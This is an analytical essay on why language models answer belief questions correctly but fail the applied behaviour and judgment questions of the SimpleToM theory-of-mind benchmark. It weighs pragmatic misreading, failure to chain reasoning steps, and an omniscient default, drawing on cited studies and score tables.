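A pragmatic misreading might also lead a model to predict that Mary will report the mold, because the model answers a different question from the one the asker meant. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people work out what a speaker means from the speaker's words. A model could misread the question even if it can infer that Mary is unaware of the mold and work out what she will do. If misreading is the cause, clearer wording should fix the problem.

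### Three possible misreadings

People usually mention a fact for a reason. One of the two sentences in the story about Mary is about the mold, so a model might assume that the mold has to affect the answer. It might then predict that she will report the mold, because the mold would seem irrelevant if she paid for the chips. This assumption could produce wrong answers to both applied questions.

A model might instead take "What will Mary do?" to mean "What should Mary do?" Many people go to chatbots for advice, and someone who brings up moldy food usually wants to know what to do about it. Safety training, which teaches a model to steer people away from harm, might make this misreading more likely. The misreading would affect only the behavior question, because the judgment question already states what Mary did.

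Models might also misread the word "reasonable." We normally call a decision reasonable if it made sense given what the person knew, but a model might judge it by the facts. Buying moldy chips is a bad purchase even if the buyer doesn't know about the mold, so a model might call it unreasonable. This misreading would affect only the judgment question, so it could explain the whole gap only in combination with one of the other misreadings.

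Models sometimes mistake the subject of a question. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) lists one such error, in which a model is asked whether Hannah thought that Abi had gone home sick and answers whether Abi really had. But that question is about a belief, and the models with the largest explicit-to-applied gaps rarely get belief questions wrong.

### An argument about children

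Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie first made this argument in 1991, about three-year-olds who fail false-belief tests. *Competence and contributions to performance in belief-desire reasoning*, by Yazdi, German and colleagues, explains that Siegal and Beattie suspected a child who hears "Where will Sally look for it?" takes the question to be about where Sally should look in order to find it. Bloom and German (2000) likewise count telling "will" from "should" among the demands of the test. When Siegal and Beattie asked where the character would look *first*, correct answers rose from 30% to 71%. Yazdi and colleagues repeated the experiment in Iran with stories that state the belief outright, so the children had to use the belief but didn't have to infer it. In one story, for example, Maryam thinks her kitten is in the kitchen, but it is in the bathroom. Of the 45 three-year-olds who heard the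 usual question, 4 got both stories right, compared with 17 of the 45 who heard "look first".

### What tests of theory of mind measure

Hu and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. They think researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. A test score is direct evidence only about the answers. A model can answer correctly for the wrong reasons, like the robot that passes the mirror test, and it can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

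One possible cause of the misreading is that researchers present the tests as text. Psychologists originally acted out false-belief stories with dolls, and a child watching them could choose what to pay attention to. A reader gets only what the writer chose to mention, and tends to assume there was a reason for mentioning it. Hu and colleagues illustrate this by adding a few sentences to Ullman's story about Sam and the transparent bag of popcorn, including one that says Sam can't taste what is in the bag. This would tell someone watching the scene nothing new, but a reader might wonder why the writer mentioned it and decide that Sam must be relying on the label.

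Their other example comes from the altered stories of Shapira and colleagues, in which a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labeled "video files". The word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect a confused character, but her boss then tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make this worse, because it may reward them for finding meaning in irrelevant details. People may be better at ignoring such signals when they know they are taking a test.

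Nobody has tested this account on SimpleToM, and it fits SimpleToM less well than it fits the stories about labels. The extra details in SimpleToM push a reader toward thinking that the character is mistaken. In Mary's story, a reader who asks why the writer mentioned the mold can easily reach the right answer, which is that Mary buys the chips without knowing about it. To go wrong, a model has to assume more specifically that the mold must influence what Mary does.

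Hu and colleagues also recommend measuring how people do on a test rather than assuming they would get everything right. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave 757 people altered false-belief stories like Ullman's, and people failed on half of the alterations too.

### Reluctance to commit to an answer

Strachan and colleagues also found a clear case of a model answering wrongly because of how it handled the question. In 2023 they gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B a set of standard tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, irony and hints, but worse on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realizing it. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The important question is whether Lisa knew the curtains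 were new.

The right answer is no, but the GPT models usually replied that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of their 349 responses stated that the character did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have been unable to infer that Lisa didn't know, they might have considered that possibility but been unable to tell that it was the most likely one, or they might have been too cautious to commit to an answer. When the researchers then asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

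The correct answer was still always "didn't know", so a model biased toward that answer would have scored just as well. To test for this bias, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested that she didn't know, that she did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed accordingly, and it was unsure most often in the neutral version. LLaMA2-70B, which had beaten people on the original test, gave much the same answers when the remark implied knowledge as when it implied nothing, so its high score probably came from a bias toward "didn't know".

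Rewording the question, without adding any information about Lisa, revealed an inference that GPT-4 had been making all along. Strachan and colleagues describe this as a gap between competence and performance, and suggest that training meant to stop GPT-4 from making up facts had left it overcautious.

The same caution can't explain the errors on SimpleToM's behavior questions. A cautious model declines to answer, but SimpleToM requires a choice, and models often choose the wrong option far more than half the time. The wording that helped GPT-4 is also already in SimpleToM's questions about whether Mary is "likely" to be aware of the mold and what she will "likely" do next, though not in its judgment question.

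### Advice instead of prediction

GPT-4o's written reasoning about Emily's toolbox gives a slight indication that it read "will" as "should". It concluded that the snake might bite the neighbor, and called alerting animal control "a more logical and safer response" than offering to help. Someone giving advice would compare the options this way, but predicting what the neighbor will do doesn't require knowing which option is safer. However, GPT-4o also wrote that the neighbor "would likely prioritize safety", which is a prediction, so the reasoning fits either reading.

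Other research suggests that models' predictions lean toward what is right or ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that their outputs shift from what is statistically likely toward an ideal. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to be helpful and well behaved. The base models were better at predicting 10,050 decisions that people made in games such as bargaining and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where people bluff and retaliate. The paper's explanation is that alignment teaches a model to predict the behavior people endorse rather than how they actually behave.

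But that explanation also implies that the base models' advantage would disappear in simpler settings without a history of earlier rounds, where people more often do what others would approve of. Mary's story is such a setting. Nobody disapproves of a shopper who pays for an ordinary-looking can of chips, so a model that predicted only approved behavior would still predict that she pays, provided it took her ignorance into account. "Should" leads to the wrong answer only if it means what would be best given all the facts. An adviser would use it in that sense, because an adviser who knew about the mold would tell Mary about it.

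The stories about healthcare products are the main evidence against this view. If models answered as advisers, they would say the athlete should avoid the cream with the banned substance, and safety-trained models would be especially likely to say so. Yet models predict behavior better in these stories than in any others.

If models made more errors in harmful stories than in harmless ones, that would not show that they misread the question as a request for advice. Misreading could explain the difference, since there is little advice to give about a toy in a school bag, but an omniscient default would explain it equally well, because a harmful fact is also a striking one. Gu and colleagues published ratings of how harmful each story is, which could be used for this comparison. They had language models write mild and severe versions of each hidden fact, so that the chips might have mold, a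 dead cockroach or several fried rats in them.

Comparing base and aligned models on SimpleToM would be more informative. If alignment causes models to read "will" as "should", a base model should do better on the behavior questions than its aligned version. Base models are often bad at answering questions in a set format, but an experimenter could compare the probabilities the models assign to the two options, as Saxena and colleagues did.

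### What "reasonable" means to a model

In one SimpleToM story, William has a large, infected spider bite on his lower stomach, and a coworker invites him to join the company's beach volleyball tournament. In the judgment question, the coworker expects William to accept enthusiastically and doesn't suggest that he see a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this unreasonable, even when prompted to think about what each person was aware of. It wrote that expecting enthusiasm without considering why William might decline was not reasonable, "regardless of awareness of the specific issue".

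Claude seems to have applied the wrong standard here, since it considered the coworker's awareness and then set it aside as irrelevant to the verdict. However, it objected that the coworker assumed too much about how William would respond, and someone could make that criticism, though it would be harsh, even if William were healthy. So Claude didn't judge the coworker only by the facts. It also wrote that the story has no information about whether the coworker knows about the bite, although it had answered the belief question correctly. This resembles GPT-4's cautious answer about Lisa and the curtains, and it occurred on the one kind of question that doesn't include the word "likely".

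Models can use "reasonable" in ways that would lead to the right answer about Mary. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated a study of how ordinary people decide whether someone was negligent. Legal theorists often say that a reasonable person weighs the costs of a precaution against its benefits, but the judgments of people in the original study depended more on whether the behavior was normal. The models' judgments did too. By that standard Mary's purchase is clearly reasonable, since nearly every shopper pays for a can of chips without opening it. But whether the purchase seems normal depends on how the model describes it. If the model describes Mary as knowingly paying for moldy chips, which would be very odd, it will call the purchase unreasonable even if it understands the word exactly as people do. Its mistake is then in how it described the situation.

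Gu and colleagues ran a test that bears on the meaning of "reasonable", though they designed it for another purpose. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five personas, such as a psychologist, an atheist philosophy lecturer and a factory worker who distrusts the COVID-19 vaccine. Giving Claude the persona of a law firm partner who specializes in healthcare raised its judgment score from 24.9% to 32.0%, while its behavior score barely changed, from 67.0% to 67.6%. We would expect this if the persona gave Claude a better idea of what "reasonable" means, since lawyers routinely ask what a person knew at the time. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating a lawyer's careful judgment.

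The effect is small, however. Claude still got more than two thirds of the judgments wrong, and the lawyer persona raised GPT-4o's score by only two points. Personas can also shift scores by a similar amount for no obvious reason. The persona of a factory worker who distrusts vaccines raised GPT-4o's accuracy on behavior questions from 49.5% to 55.8%, although distrusting vaccines has nothing to do with predicting what shoppers do.

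### Rewording the judgment question

Gu and colleagues tested whether the wording caused the low judgment scores by trying several alternatives on Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Some versions changed the answers, for example by replacing "not reasonable" with "irresponsible" or adding a third option. Others changed the question to ask whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay. No model scored above 30% on any version. Gu and colleagues conclude that the problem is the models' ability to apply what they infer, not the wording.

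The models answered just as badly when asked whether Mary did something wrong, which rules out some simple explanations. If they had an odd understanding of the word "reasonable", this wording should have helped, because "wrong of Mary" points more directly at Mary than at how the purchase turned out.

But none of the rewordings that Gu and colleagues list includes "given what she knew" or otherwise specifies the standard for judging her. A model could judge the purchase by the facts in every version, because calling it wrong or irresponsible makes as much sense on that standard as calling it unreasonable.

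The rewordings could also mislead a careful reader because, like the standard question, they all mention that Mary paid for the chips and did not report the mold. In three of the four, she "chose" to pay and not to report it. Nobody can choose not to report something they have never noticed, so the word "chose" suggests that Mary knew. Some versions include "irresponsible" among the answers, an option that Gu and colleagues produced by asking language models to describe Mary's behavior on the assumption that she did know. These changes may well have made the intended reading harder to find.

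The reply is therefore strong evidence that models don't misunderstand one particular word, but only weak evidence that they don't misunderstand the standard. It also covers only the judgment question. Gu and colleagues list no rewordings of the behavior question, where an assumption about relevance or a confusion of "will" with "should" would cause wrong answers.

### Evidence from people

If the questions were ambiguous, people should misread them too. Gu and colleagues collected answers from people at two stages, and only the answers from the later stage are good evidence on this point.

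The annotators who selected the stories had passed an entry test that 81 of 100 applicants failed. But the form they filled in introduced the key fact as something the character is *not* aware of. They never had to predict Mary's behavior without a reminder of her ignorance, and the form didn't ask whether paying was reasonable. Their agreement shows that the right answers follow once a reader bears in mind that Mary is unaware, but not how someone without that reminder would understand the questions.

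The later stage did test the questions. Gu and colleagues took five stories from each of the ten situations and collected one human answer to each of the 150 questions about them. People's accuracy fell much less from the belief questions to the applied ones than models' accuracy does. With only 50 answers to each kind of question, even a score of 90% could be off by about 8 points. But the difference between people and models is far larger than that, so the questions can't be ambiguous in a way that misleads readers in general.

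They might still mislead models in particular. People answering an online survey know they are taking part in research, and they have no reason to think a stranger wants advice about chips. Models are trained on many conversations in which the user does want advice. People and models may also have received different instructions. The selection stage came with detailed instructions and worked examples, and Gu and colleagues used a similar process to collect the later answers. As Millière and Rathkopf point out, a comparison is unfair if only the people receive guidance on the task.

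If models misread the questions and people don't, it is less clear that the models' theory of mind is intact. Understanding a question requires working out what the asker wants to know, which is an inference about someone's mind. Hu and colleagues note that psychologists disagree about whether understanding what speakers mean depends on theory of mind or is a separate ability. If it depends on theory of mind, a model that misreads the question may reason correctly about Mary but badly about the person asking.

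### Questions that fix the standard

A better test would make clear what the question is about without revealing what Mary knows. The obvious way is to ask whether paying was reasonable "given what she knew". The model would still have to work out what she knew, but the wording would also prompt it to consider her knowledge, as an awareness cue does. Higher scores could therefore mean either that the model had been misreading the question or that it had been defaulting to an all-knowing standpoint until prompted.

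Questions that don't mention knowledge avoid this problem. An experimenter could pair each one with a question about the same events that has the opposite answer. Two recent studies use similar pairs for other purposes. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asks who is likely to be selected, for a job, for example, and who should be. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks whether it is right to report someone's misconduct and whether people do report it. For SimpleToM, the pairs might look like this.

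| Possible misreading | Clearer question | Paired question with the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| The mold must matter because the story mentions it | Some details may not affect the answer. What will Mary likely do next? | The same question about a shopper who has looked inside the can |
| "Will" means "should" | A camera filmed Mary at the register. What does the film most likely show? | What is the best thing to do with a can of moldy chips? |
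| "Reasonable" depends on the facts | Does Mary deserve criticism for paying? | Did Mary's purchase turn out badly? |

A model that had been misreading the original questions should now answer both questions in each pair correctly. For example, it would answer that the purchase turned out badly but that Mary doesn't deserve criticism for it. A model with an omniscient default should still answer that she deserves criticism, because nothing in the new question directs it to her point of view.

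The paired questions also guard against a problem in the research on children. Luca Surian and Alan Leslie proposed that "look first" helps by drawing attention to the place where the character last saw the object, not by clarifying the question. A child might also take "first" as a sign that the real location is the wrong answer. Yazdi and colleagues checked for this with stories in which the character's belief was true. Seven of the nine children who heard "look first" answered correctly when the belief was false, and seven of nine did so when it was true, so they weren't simply avoiding the real location. The group was tiny, and the result doesn't rule out Surian and Leslie's proposal. For models, an experimenter could run hundreds of pairs and try several clear wordings of each question. If the only wordings that helped were those that also drew attention to Mary's point of view, misreading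 would be the less likely explanation.

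## The view that models cannot chain the two reasoning steps

A model might be able to infer that Mary is unaware of the mold, and to predict that an unaware shopper will pay, but be unable to do both before it answers. On this view, the model lacks composition, the ability to feed the result of one inference into a second. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may have the relevant knowledge about a character's beliefs but have difficulty connecting it to the character's actions.

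### How the first result could arrive too late

A language model processes text through layers in a fixed order, with each layer working on the output of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model must produce its next token. In most models, the output of a later layer cannot reach an earlier layer until that token has been produced.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before it can look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. Earlier research suggests that models store a fact mainly in a few neighboring layers. If the model identifies Lennon in layer 20 but the fact about his marriage is stored in layer 10, it has already passed the layer where it could look up his spouse. If facts were spread evenly across the layers,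 the two facts would be in the right order about half the time.

Similarly, the model might infer that Mary can't see the mold, but only after the layers that link a shopper's ignorance to paying. It would then choose her action without using that inference, even though it could report the inference if asked about her awareness. This is a conjecture, since models may not store general expectations about unaware shoppers the way they store specific facts, such as who is married to whom.

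The order of the layers isn't the whole problem even for facts. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to learn the facts it needed first in its lower layers and the facts it needed second in higher ones, but it still couldn't combine them. They suggest that a model learns separately to produce a name as an answer and to start a lookup from that name, and that the internal form suited to one task may not suit the other. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a result that fits this suggestion. After Lin and colleagues gave a model extra training in mapping each intermediate name to itself, it could answer two-step questions of a kind it had never practiced.

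Models can also fail after retrieving the intermediate result. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which models retrieved the correct intermediate name, but their higher layers often didn't use it. This is the closest parallel to a model that infers that Mary doesn't know something and then doesn't use that inference.

### Two-step questions about facts

Ofir Press and colleagues named this kind of failure the compositionality gap in 2022. The gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong despite answering both underlying questions correctly. They found a gap in the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and general knowledge, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found one in newer models.

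The explicit-to-applied gap measures something slightly different. SimpleToM includes questions about whether Mary is aware of the mold and what she will do, but no separate question about what a shopper who doesn't know about mold would do. A low behavior score could therefore mean that the model can't make that prediction at all. A belief reminder comes closer to testing the prediction separately, because it gives the model the belief.

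A different weakness of factual questions is that a model may have seen the answer to the whole question during training. Balesni and colleagues avoided this by inventing facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models on hundreds of such facts and asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the separate facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

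This failure depended on how the models encountered the facts. Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language and the year that language was released. It answered about 20% of those questions correctly without writing out its reasoning, compared with almost none when both facts were invented and learned separately.

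SimpleToM is more like these easier cases. The story is in the prompt, and the model learned about opaque cans and ordinary shoppers from a lot of text. A complete inability to combine separately learned facts is therefore little evidence about how models handle the story about Mary.

### What newer models can do without writing

Models have become much better at silent two-step reasoning, in which they answer without writing any steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested this with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The questions were designed so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

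| Model | Two steps (% correct) | Three steps (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly when the prompt repeated the problem and included tables of all the facts it might need. This was much easier than recalling the facts, because the model only had to match text in the prompt.

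OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can chain more than two steps. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts without writing any reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. From 24 such prompts, Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps and Sol two or three.

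The design of Astra may explain the difference. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, which uses some of its layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that this adds computation before the model produces its next token. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from early layers. If a result arrived too late for those layers to use on one pass, they could use it on the next, much as repeated calculation led Geiping's experimental model to "glow sticks".

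Some recent models cannot chain two steps silently. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, with a prompt that gave three people's birth years and three statements that two people were born in the same year. Every model could repeat a stated birth year almost perfectly, but most stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing when they had to combine two statements. The best reached about 50%, and its advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

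These results make a failure of composition plausible for the older and smaller models that did badly on SimpleToM, but it is less plausible as a general limit on the strongest models of 2026. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes without writing out any reasoning. A person needs only seconds to predict what Mary will do. However, the time a person takes is a rough guide to the number of dependent steps, and Subramani notes that Astra still fails some chains that someone who knew the facts could solve in under two minutes.

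GPT-6 Astra would be a good test of this view. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* lists Sally–Anne stories among the tasks on which Astra does much better than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. If composition is the only cause of the explicit-to-applied gap, a model that can chain four steps without writing them out should have almost no gap.

When Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60%. Another test would be to add the same count to SimpleToM's behavior questions and give them to older models. Higher scores would support the view that models fail to chain the two steps, because the count gives them more computation without clarifying the question or stating what Mary knows.

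### Why scores far below half need a biased fallback

A model that can't chain the steps still has to choose an answer. Let *c* be the share of questions on which chaining succeeds, and *r* the model's accuracy on the rest. If successful chaining always gives the right answer, the model's overall accuracy *p* is:

*p = c + (1 − c)r*

If the model guesses whenever chaining fails, *r* is 0.5 and its accuracy can't fall below 0.5, even if chaining never succeeds. But Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.10 on the judgment questions. With *r* at 0.5, the equation gives *c* = −0.8, which is impossible.

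Accuracy can't be lower than *r*, so *r* must be 0.10 or less. When chaining failed, the model must therefore have chosen "not reasonable" at least 90% of the time. An inability to chain the steps can't explain this score unless something also biases the model's answers when chaining fails.

Biased fallbacks do occur with factual questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models answered nearly all of the individual steps correctly when asked them separately, but only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions. Their errors were typically the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

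Falling back on the intermediate result wouldn't lead to the wrong answer about Mary. That result is that she doesn't know about the mold, which isn't one of the options and, if anything, points toward paying. The model has to be falling back on something else, such as an omniscient default or a habit of calling actions unreasonable.

If the fallback is always wrong, *r* is zero and *p* equals *c*. A score of 10% could then equally mean that chaining succeeded in 10% of the stories, or that the model took Mary's point of view in 10% of them and had no difficulty with chaining. The omniscient default therefore explains the score without assuming any trouble with chaining.

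A score near 50% is also ambiguous. GPT-4o got 49.5% of the behavior questions right, and very different combinations produce almost the same result.

| Share of questions where chaining succeeds (*c*) | Accuracy when it fails (*r*) | Overall accuracy (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the model never chains the steps and always guesses. In the bottom row, it chains them half the time and chooses the wrong action the other half. GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely between situations, so it wasn't always guessing, but this doesn't determine *c*.

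Stories in which Mary does know about the mold would settle the matter. Suppose the fallback ignores what she knows and so predicts that she will report the mold equally often in both kinds of story. When she knows, reporting it is the right answer, so the fallback's accuracy becomes 1 − *r*. Let *q* be the model's overall accuracy on these new stories. If chaining succeeds as often as before, then:

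*q = c + (1 − c)(1 − r)*

Adding the two equations eliminates the unknown *r* and gives *p + q = 1 + c*, so *c = p + q − 1*. A model that always guessed would score 0.5 on both kinds of story, which gives a *c* of 0. A model that chained the steps half the time and was otherwise always wrong about an unaware Mary would score 0.5 on those stories and 1 on the other kind, which gives a *c* of 0.5.

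The stories about Ed and his keys already come in such pairs. The table applies the formula to the scores that Kouwenhoven and colleagues reported for three OLMo 2 models. Here *c* estimates how often a model's answer followed from what Ed had seen.

| Model | *c* for where Ed "thinks" the keys are | *c* for where he "goes" |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 13B | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 32B | 0.33 | 0.58 |

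If going from a belief to an action is an extra step that models find hard, *c* should be lower for "goes". It is lower only in the smallest model. The estimates are rough, because each score covers only 48 stories. A model might also predict where Ed goes from where he last saw the keys, without inferring a belief. But that would be a problem for this view too, because an applied question wouldn't always require two steps.

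### Whether each added step costs accuracy

Gu and colleagues count the belief question as one reasoning step, the behavior question as two and the judgment question as three. A model that has difficulty chaining steps should do worse on each successive question, and most of the 21 models did. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, getting the behavior question wrong and the judgment question right in 33% of stories.

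This model's results also count against a chain. Its verdict on Mary's behavior was right in about 56% of the stories where it predicted that behavior correctly and in about 54% of those where it didn't. If it had to predict the behavior before judging it, a wrong prediction should usually have led to a wrong verdict.

This isn't strong evidence about other models, since Llama-3.1-8B may have been guessing at the verdicts. The exception also depends on how researchers score the answers. When Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options instead, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.9% on behavior and 26.2% on judgment, which is the expected order. But their method produced a new exception in Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 74.0% on judgment, while its published averages imply only about 51% on behavior.

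Gu and colleagues also summarize the results by recording each model's first mistake in the sequence from belief to behavior to judgment. If models chain these steps, the summary shows where the chain first breaks, but it can't show that models chain them. It counts a model that gets the behavior wrong and the judgment right as failing at behavior, and omits the correct judgment, which is evidence against chaining.

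The judgment question already states that Mary paid, so it may not need the extra step. If it doesn't, a model that can't chain the two reasoning steps should do about equally badly on both applied questions. Claude 3 Opus did far worse on the judgment question, so it must have a separate bias toward answering "not reasonable".

The number of steps also can't explain why models predict behavior so well in the healthcare stories. A defender of this view could reply that some steps are easier to chain than others. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 52% of two-step questions that used better-known facts and 31% of those that didn't. The healthcare stories could similarly make a character's ignorance more prominent and so easier to use. But Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with the better-known facts, so prominence doesn't always help.

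### When models can write the steps out

Reasoning models can write that Mary doesn't know about the mold and then use that sentence to predict what she will do, so they don't have to combine the two steps in a single pass. If that were the only problem, they should do well on SimpleToM, but GPT-5 still did badly on both applied questions.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step doesn't reliably help either. Gu and colleagues found that it barely changed Llama-3.1-405B's behavior score, which went from 58.2% to 57.2%. It raised the model's judgment score from 10.0% to 35.2%, which is still well below chance.

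Gu and colleagues reply that a model can write many reasoning steps and still omit the one it needs. GPT-4o's reasoning about Emily's toolbox, for example, never addressed whether the neighbor knew about the snake. OpenAI's reasoning models may make the same mistake, but OpenAI doesn't show their full reasoning, so outsiders can't easily check.

This reply explains how the view could be right despite the poor scores of reasoning models, but it also weakens the view considerably. A model that never considers what the neighbor knows has no intermediate result to pass on, so it fails before it has to combine the two steps. The omniscient default describes that failure better.

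Researchers could separate the cases by reading the reasoning behind wrong answers. If the reasoning omits what the character knows, the model may have defaulted to the narrator's standpoint. If it includes the false claim that the character knows the relevant fact, the model has failed to infer the belief. The failure is clearly one of composition only if the reasoning correctly identifies the character as ignorant of the fact but the model still predicts an action that requires knowing it. Even then, the written steps may not have determined the answer.

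Oh and colleagues tried to make models write out the step from belief to action. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. Before predicting what Noor will do, the model writes an if-then rule, such as that if Noor thinks there is oat milk in the pitcher, she will make the latte with it.

The researchers tested five Qwen-2.5 models on four collections of theory-of-mind questions. Asking the models for a rule raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 52.4% without any training. Training them to copy example rules and answers worked less well than training them on the answers alone. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and the right format, worked better. Models that learned to write a rule reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for models that learned to reason freely.

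It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better composition. Of the four collections, only BigToM specifically tests the relation between beliefs and actions. Writing rules instead of reasoning freely gained the three largest models between 0.3 and 2.4 points on BigToM, but more than 11 points on HiToM, which is about what characters think other characters believe. These models already scored above 90% on BigToM, which left less room for improvement, but most of the benefit still came from questions that don't ask what anyone will do.

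A rule about what Noor thinks also directs the model to her point of view, so it should help a model that defaults to an omniscient view. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward didn't check whether a rule was correct or whether the model used it. They also acknowledge that the gains might have come from having the model write something short and structured. A better comparison would include rules of the same form that connect two facts about the milk without mentioning Noor's beliefs.

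### Whether the second step works by itself

The failure is one of composition only if models can also predict behavior once they have the belief. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) separates the two abilities by giving models the correct beliefs in some conditions, so that any remaining errors must come from using them. It found that some models inferred beliefs well but didn't plan the best actions. But planning under several constraints is harder than predicting that Mary will pay, so this result doesn't show that the same models would get her behavior wrong.

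Saxena and colleagues ran a similar test on DynToM, giving three models tables of the characters' mental states so that the models didn't have to work them out. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% without any help to 42.2% with the tables, Llama-3.1-8B's from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss-20B's from 13.0% to 14.5%.

If these models could already use mental states and only had trouble inferring them in time, the tables should have helped much more. The models apparently had difficulty reasoning about how mental states relate to each other and change, even when they were given the states. DynToM questions have seven or eight options and cover several scenes, so they demand much more than SimpleToM's. But the DynToM results still show that a model can fail an applied question because it can't do the second step, in which case it doesn't have two working steps to chain.

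## What success with hints and examples reveals

Giving models the characters' mental states helped little on DynToM. Similar help often works very well on SimpleToM, where comparing different kinds of help can show what a model was missing. A belief reminder states the belief and signals that it matters. An awareness cue only signals that the belief matters, and a plain chain of thought only lets the model write before it answers.

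### Cues and written reasoning

Gu and colleagues tried these kinds of help on GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The awareness cue was an instruction to "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of". The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no help, with a chain of thought, with the cue and with both.

| Model and question | No help | Writing only | Cue only | Both |
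|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behavior | 49.5 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, behavior | 58.2 | 57.2 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behavior | 67.0 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o, judgment | 15.3 | 39.2 | 20.5 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, judgment | 10.0 | 35.2 | 15.4 | 79.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment | 24.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 77.8 |

The cue alone raised the behavior scores by 19 to 25 points, although the models still had to answer immediately. This is evidence against a failure of composition as the main cause of the errors on behavior questions. The cue was in the system prompt, before the story. These models process text in order, so they had finished processing the cue before they reached the mold, and the extra words couldn't give them more computation about Mary. They still had to get from her situation to her behavior in a single pass. Llama did so in 83% of stories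 with the cue, while letting it write before answering, without the cue, didn't help it at all.

An omniscient default explains this well, because the models seem to have had an ability they didn't use until the prompt pointed to awareness. A pragmatic misreading could also explain it, since the cue hints at what the asker wants to know.

But the hint had to be quite specific. Gu and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told the models to consider the mental state of everyone involved, without mentioning awareness. Behavior scores changed by between −2 and +6 points, and judgment scores by about 2 points at most. This suggests that the models needed more than a reason to leave the narrator's standpoint, since this prompt should have given them one.

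Judgment is different because GPT-4o and Llama needed both the cue and room to write. Writing alone raised GPT-4o's score by 24 points and the cue alone raised it by 5, but together they raised it by 71. Llama's figures are almost the same. Claude depended less on the combination, since the cue alone raised its score to about 50%.

Two problems together could produce this pattern. An omniscient default would explain why writing alone isn't enough, since the model's written reasoning would cover the mold but not Mary's awareness of it. A failure of composition would explain why the cue alone isn't enough, since the model might represent Mary's ignorance but fail to use it to reach a verdict in the same pass. Misreading "reasonable" fits less well as the only problem, because the cue indicates that awareness matters and so should have helped with or without writing.

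This comparison is flawed because the cue came after the question when the models could write, but before the story when they had to answer immediately. An instruction right next to the question may have more influence. Researchers could check this by putting the cue after the question and still asking for an immediate answer. If GPT-4o's judgment score then rose far above 20.5%, the position of the cue would explain much of the models' apparent need to write.

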